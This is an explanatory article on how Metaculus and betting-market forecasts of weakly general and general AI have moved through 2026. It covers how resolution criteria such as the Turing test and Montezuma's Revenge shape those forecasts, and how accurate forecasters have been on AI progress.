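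There is a good case that AI has met the weak question's criteria in spirit. Anthony wanted to know when one program could handle conversation, common sense, school mathematics and a difficult game. Astra can clearly do the last three, and an older model from the same company was judged human more often than real people were in 15-minute conversations. The remaining objections concern room counts, pauses and the length of the conversation. A forecaster who predicted 2026 might think it unfair to lose points because no one kept a list of rooms.

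Still, the question should stay open until someone supplies the missing evidence. The Turing test was always the hardest of the four, and the results with cooperating humans suggest that a longer test with determined judges could have a different result. Forecasters on the other side also relied on the written conditions. One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market tied to the same question, cited the unified-system rule and Montezuma's Revenge as the reasons for betting against it.

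The question resolves to the date when the successful system was first publicly described, which could also be well before the ruling. If a test in 2027 showed that Astra meets all four criteria, the answer could still be September 2026. The October forecast already included this kind of possibility, with a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, although some of that may have come from old forecasts that users had not updated.

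## How have the forecasts moved, and how much depends on the definition?

The medians on both questions fell by decades between 2020 and 2023, drifted later during 2025, and fell again in mid-2026. The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the weak question's median was around 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had forecast. By the time of the article, 747 people had forecast and the median was January 2026. The general question's median had dropped by about 25 years in one year.

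The dates in brackets in the table are the dates by which users gave the event a 25% and a 75% chance of happening. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded the medians for October 2022. Most of the later figures come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, including two that Longterm Wiki stored in early 2026, so a forecast can be somewhat older than the date beside it.

| Date | Weak question | General question |
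|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| 2022, a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February–March 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 (1 Sep 2025–8 May 2029) | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026–18 Apr 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025–9 May 2030) | – |
| August 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026–5 Jun 2030) | – |
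| October 2025 | October 2027 | Mid-2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029–Jun 2041) |
| July 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026–1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028–Oct 2036) |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 Apr 2030 |

The latest known forecast for the weak question is 3 September 2027. It appears on Metaculus pages saved in October 2026, but a copy from 26 July shows the same dates for both questions, so the forecast predates GPT-6 Astra's run at Montezuma's Revenge. Users put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which was still in the future when they made the forecast.

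### Why the dates slipped in 2025

During 2025, the weak question's median date moved about a year further into the future. A median also moves later when time passes and no system meets the criteria, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters were losing confidence.

In early March 2025, the quartiles on Anthony's question were 1 September 2025, 14 October 2026 and 8 May 2029. Imagine a forecaster with exactly these beliefs who learns nothing by 1 September except that the question is still open. She had put 25% of her probability before that date, and has to discard it. Her new median splits the remaining 75% in half, so it is the date by which her original forecast reached

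25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%.

That is halfway between 50% and 75%. If her probability was spread evenly between those two quartiles, her new median is halfway between 14 October 2026 and 8 May 2029, which is 25 January 2028. It has moved 15 months later in half a year, although she is no more pessimistic. She still thinks 2028 is exactly as likely, compared with 2029, as she did in March. (The even spread exaggerates the shift a little, because forecasts like these usually put more probability just after the median than near the upper quartile.)

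The actual median at the end of August 2025 was 19 April 2027, so it had moved much less than the calculation suggests. Encouraging news about AI may have offset part of the effect. Many users also leave old forecasts in place until they next visit the question, which keeps probability on dates that have already passed. The same calculation from the August quartiles gives a median of about 10 November 2028 once 9 January 2026 has passed. The June 2026 median was again earlier than that, so elapsed time is enough to explain the whole drift.

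The passage of time explains less of the general question's move from April 2030 to April 2033. Metaculus' February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by October 2026, and only part of that probability had expired a year later. If it was spread evenly over the 20 months, about 15 percentage points had expired, which would move the median to around September 2032. The rest of the shift probably reflects somewhat more pessimistic views or a change in who was forecasting. The number of forecasters grew from 1,499 to about 1,800 over that year, and newcomers have disproportionate influence because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in the community prediction.

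### Why they fell again in 2026

Both Metaculus medians moved earlier in mid-2026. In a copy from 20 June, the median for the general question was February 2033. Five weeks later it was more than two years earlier, and the median for the weak question had moved more than nine months earlier. Elapsed time can only push a median later, so these changes must have another cause.

News about AI is the most likely cause of the shift. Changes in wording are an unlikely explanation, because the known edits to the general question had all happened by March. New forecasters could have contributed, but there were not many of them. The upper quartiles moved most, as users had mainly given up on the late dates. The weak question's upper quartile came forward by more than two years, while its lower quartile came forward by less than two months. By 6 December, the general question's median on Metaculus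 was 15 April 2030, within two weeks of its February 2025 value, although almost two more years had passed without an announcement.

### The same tests, but different forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives an idea of how much the forecasts depend on who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests. One question was nearly the same as Metaculus's general question. It kept the two-hour Turing test, the broad exam knowledge and the APPS problems, but replaced the model car with learning Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours.

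According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. Metaculus users forecast 2040 on the same day, so two groups of experienced forecasters differed by 20 years on almost the same tests. The tournament's list was probably easier because it didn't require a robot, which makes the gap more striking. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AI to progress quickly may be more likely to answer this one.

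The definition mattered at least as much. After the tournament, the institute asked the superforecasters about AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation of the world. They gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although as a group they thought a machine would probably pass the four tests by 2060. The comparison is imperfect because 78 superforecasters answered the later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy, and only 32 to 34 had given dates for the tests. Even so, such a large difference is hard to attribute to a change of respondents.

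The gap between Metaculus users' forecast dates for weakly general AI and general AI shrank from 12 years in October 2022 to about three in July 2026. But the gap grew relative to the time left. The expected wait for general AI was about three times as long as the wait for weakly general AI in 2022, and almost four times as long in July 2026.

### Turing tests and company announcements

Other platforms mostly use one of two simpler definitions: a demanding Turing test, or a company's word.

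In October 2025, the Metaculus median for Barnett's long, informed, adversarial Turing test was 10 May 2029. This was about four years earlier than the median for the general question, which makes sense because the general question also requires the car and the two written tests. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) covers the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, and users that month put the chance of a yes at 85%.

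These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The quartiles for the long, informed test imply only about a 54% chance of a pass before 2030. Its expert judges should make it harder than Kurzweil's test, but its pass mark is lenient. The two questions also have different forecasters (175 and 525), and some of the 525 may not have looked at their forecasts for years.

Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, have contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces a rule for the Kalshi contract that relies on OpenAI to verify the outcome. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives Polymarket's version, which also accepts an announcement by "an official representative of the company". Neither rule sets a standard of human performance. Traders have to predict what OpenAI will find it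 useful to say, and whether a remark like the one Greg Brockman gave as a personal view in September 2026 would count.

*Forecasting AGI* (2025) compared several of these markets in February 2025. Traders on Manifold put the chance of AGI that year at 14%, using a definition based on "any intellectual task that a human being can" perform. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave higher odds, 24% and 27%, that OpenAI would announce AGI that year. *Forecasting AGI* suggests this is because OpenAI might announce AGI as marketing. When The Information later looked at Kalshi and Polymarket, traders there put the chance of an announcement in the following year at 11% to 15%.

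| Question | What settles it | Human standard | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament question | Four tests, without the model car | Much as in the general question | 2060 for superforecasters, 2046 for experts (October 2022) |
| Barnett's later question | Turing test of at least two hours | Participants who are experts on AI | 10 May 2029 (October 2025) |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 24 hours of interviews | Three human participants | 85% before 2030 (October 2025) |
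| Manifold's AGI clock | "High quality" Turing test | Human participants, otherwise unspecified | 2036 or 2038 (by March 2026) |
| Manifold's yearly markets | Judgement about intellectual tasks | "A human being" | 47% before 2028 (February 2025) |
| Kalshi | OpenAI's announcement | None | 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| Polymarket | OpenAI's announcement | None | 12% before 2027 (June 2026) |

### Manifold's AGI clock

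The large countdown clock on Manifold's AI page is based on its *AGI When?* market. The dates on saved copies of that market are misleading. Going by them, its expected year jumped from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 in May 2026, just before Metaculus users became more optimistic.

The stored copy of Manifold's market with the 2032 figure is probably from late 2024, because traders' comments treat OpenAI's o1 model as new and GPT-5 as unreleased. The copy with the 2046 figure is probably older than the copies stored in March 2026, because it lacks comments from early 2026 that appear in them. The figures with more reliable dates are 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in May 2025, and 2036 or 2038 by March 2026. The 2046 figure was most likely a temporary spike before March 2026.

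A spike of that size can happen without a change of opinion. The last two figures come from copies with identical comments, one showing 2036 and the other 2038, and a trader had complained earlier that one player could swing the market. The clock shows an average instead of a median. All years from 2049 onwards count as 2049, so moving 10% of the probability from 2029 to 2049 adds two years to the average. One trader noticed that the clock showed 2031 when 62% of the market's probability was on 2025 to 2029.

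To reach an average of 2046, traders would have to put a great deal of money on the last few years. If the rest of the probability averaged 2031, the share on 2049 would need to be

(2046 − 2031) / (2049 − 2031) ≈ 83%.

Traders probably didn't believe this about AGI, though some may have believed it about the test. One sold shares because the market requires somebody to organise a proper Turing test and somebody to build a leading model that pretends to be human, which could take years after AGI exists. The clock therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the test.

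Manifold's copy of the general question is a closer comparison because it uses Metaculus's criteria. In April 2026, its expected year was 2036, while Metaculus's median was late 2032 or early 2033. Manifold's market had few traders, and its figure is also an average, which a long tail of late dates raises.

### Do forecasters answer the headline or the fine print?

Critics suspect that many Metaculus users forecast their own idea of AGI and ignore the resolution criteria. When the medians were around 2027 and 2032, some argued that nobody who had read the criteria could believe such early dates. They pointed out that a chatbot's refusals would give it away in the Turing test, and that the criteria then limited how many SAT exams could be in the training data.

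Other forecasters replied that regular users are used to checking how a question's conditions differ from its title, since the conditions decide their scores. They also noted that the tests are all quite short. An early forecast is not necessarily careless, because someone could expect a machine to pass these tests by 2027 and still doubt that it could do most office work.

Someone who read only the titles would expect "weakly general" AI before "general" AI, so the weak question's consistently earlier median doesn't show whether forecasters are using the detailed criteria. The reasons users give are better evidence. On 6 December 2026, the general question's page listed a dozen factors that might hasten or delay the result, including funding, chip export controls, a war over Taiwan and a blog post about an intelligence explosion. None of them mentioned robots, model kits or Turing tests,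 even though the question remains open because of the model car and long Turing test requirements. The list seems to be about AGI in general, although broad factors like funding also affect robotics, and a few users may have written the whole list.

Forecasts on another Metaculus question support this. In mid-2026, Metaculus users expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the weakly general median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general question. Yet a superintelligence should be able to do what the general question requires, including building a model car. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Someone who took the criteria literally could also argue that the public tests will come late. Still, the simplest explanation is that people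 have different things in mind when they answer each question.

Forecasters have little incentive to read the resolution criteria carefully when a question may not resolve for years. They have more incentive on the "weakly general AI" question, where traders and forecasters do argue about the unified-system rule and the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The critics therefore seem to have the better case on the "general AI" question, whose median probably blends a forecast about the tests with a forecast about AGI.

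Leaving out detailed resolution criteria would not help. After betting on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, traders disagreed over whether to judge AGI by an extreme Turing test or by the ability to work as a remote employee. Many had apparently bet "no" because they thought no Turing test would be enough.

### How accurate have Metaculus's AI forecasts been?

Neither question has resolved, so the nearest evidence is Metaculus's record on shorter-term questions about AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 of them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias.

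Prieto found that the forecasts narrowly beat chance. About 70% of them scored better than a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range. Despite the prize money, the forecasts scored worse than Metaculus's forecasts on other numerical questions.

Metaculus had reached a more favourable verdict earlier that year, when it reviewed 152 resolved AI questions. On yes-or-no questions it used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the community prediction scored 0.207. That sounds like a small improvement, but even a perfect judge of probabilities cannot score zero on uncertain events. If she says 71% about events that happen 71% of the time, her average score is

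0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.206.

On numerical questions, the community prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for an even spread. Part of the disagreement with Prieto comes from Prieto's scoring rule, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily. One of the Metaculus reviewers acknowledged that the worst numerical forecasts about AI had been overconfident. Metaculus also cautioned that a good record across all AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one, such as the date of AGI.

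More recent evidence suggests that forecasters still underestimate progress on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts and the public with the progress of the previous 18 months. All three groups had been too cautious, superforecasters and the public most of all. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the result formally. Most forecasters were right,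 however, that there would be no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

Todd did not score Metaculus's community prediction, but the pattern matches what Prieto found there three years earlier. The pattern would suggest that both AGI medians are too late, since most of the criteria are benchmarks or similar tests. But January 2026, the weak question's median in 2023, has passed and the question is still open. One miss is weak evidence, because an event should come after a well-judged median half the time. The miss may also reflect which tests are left, since developers have much less reason to organise a long Turing test than to raise benchmark scores.
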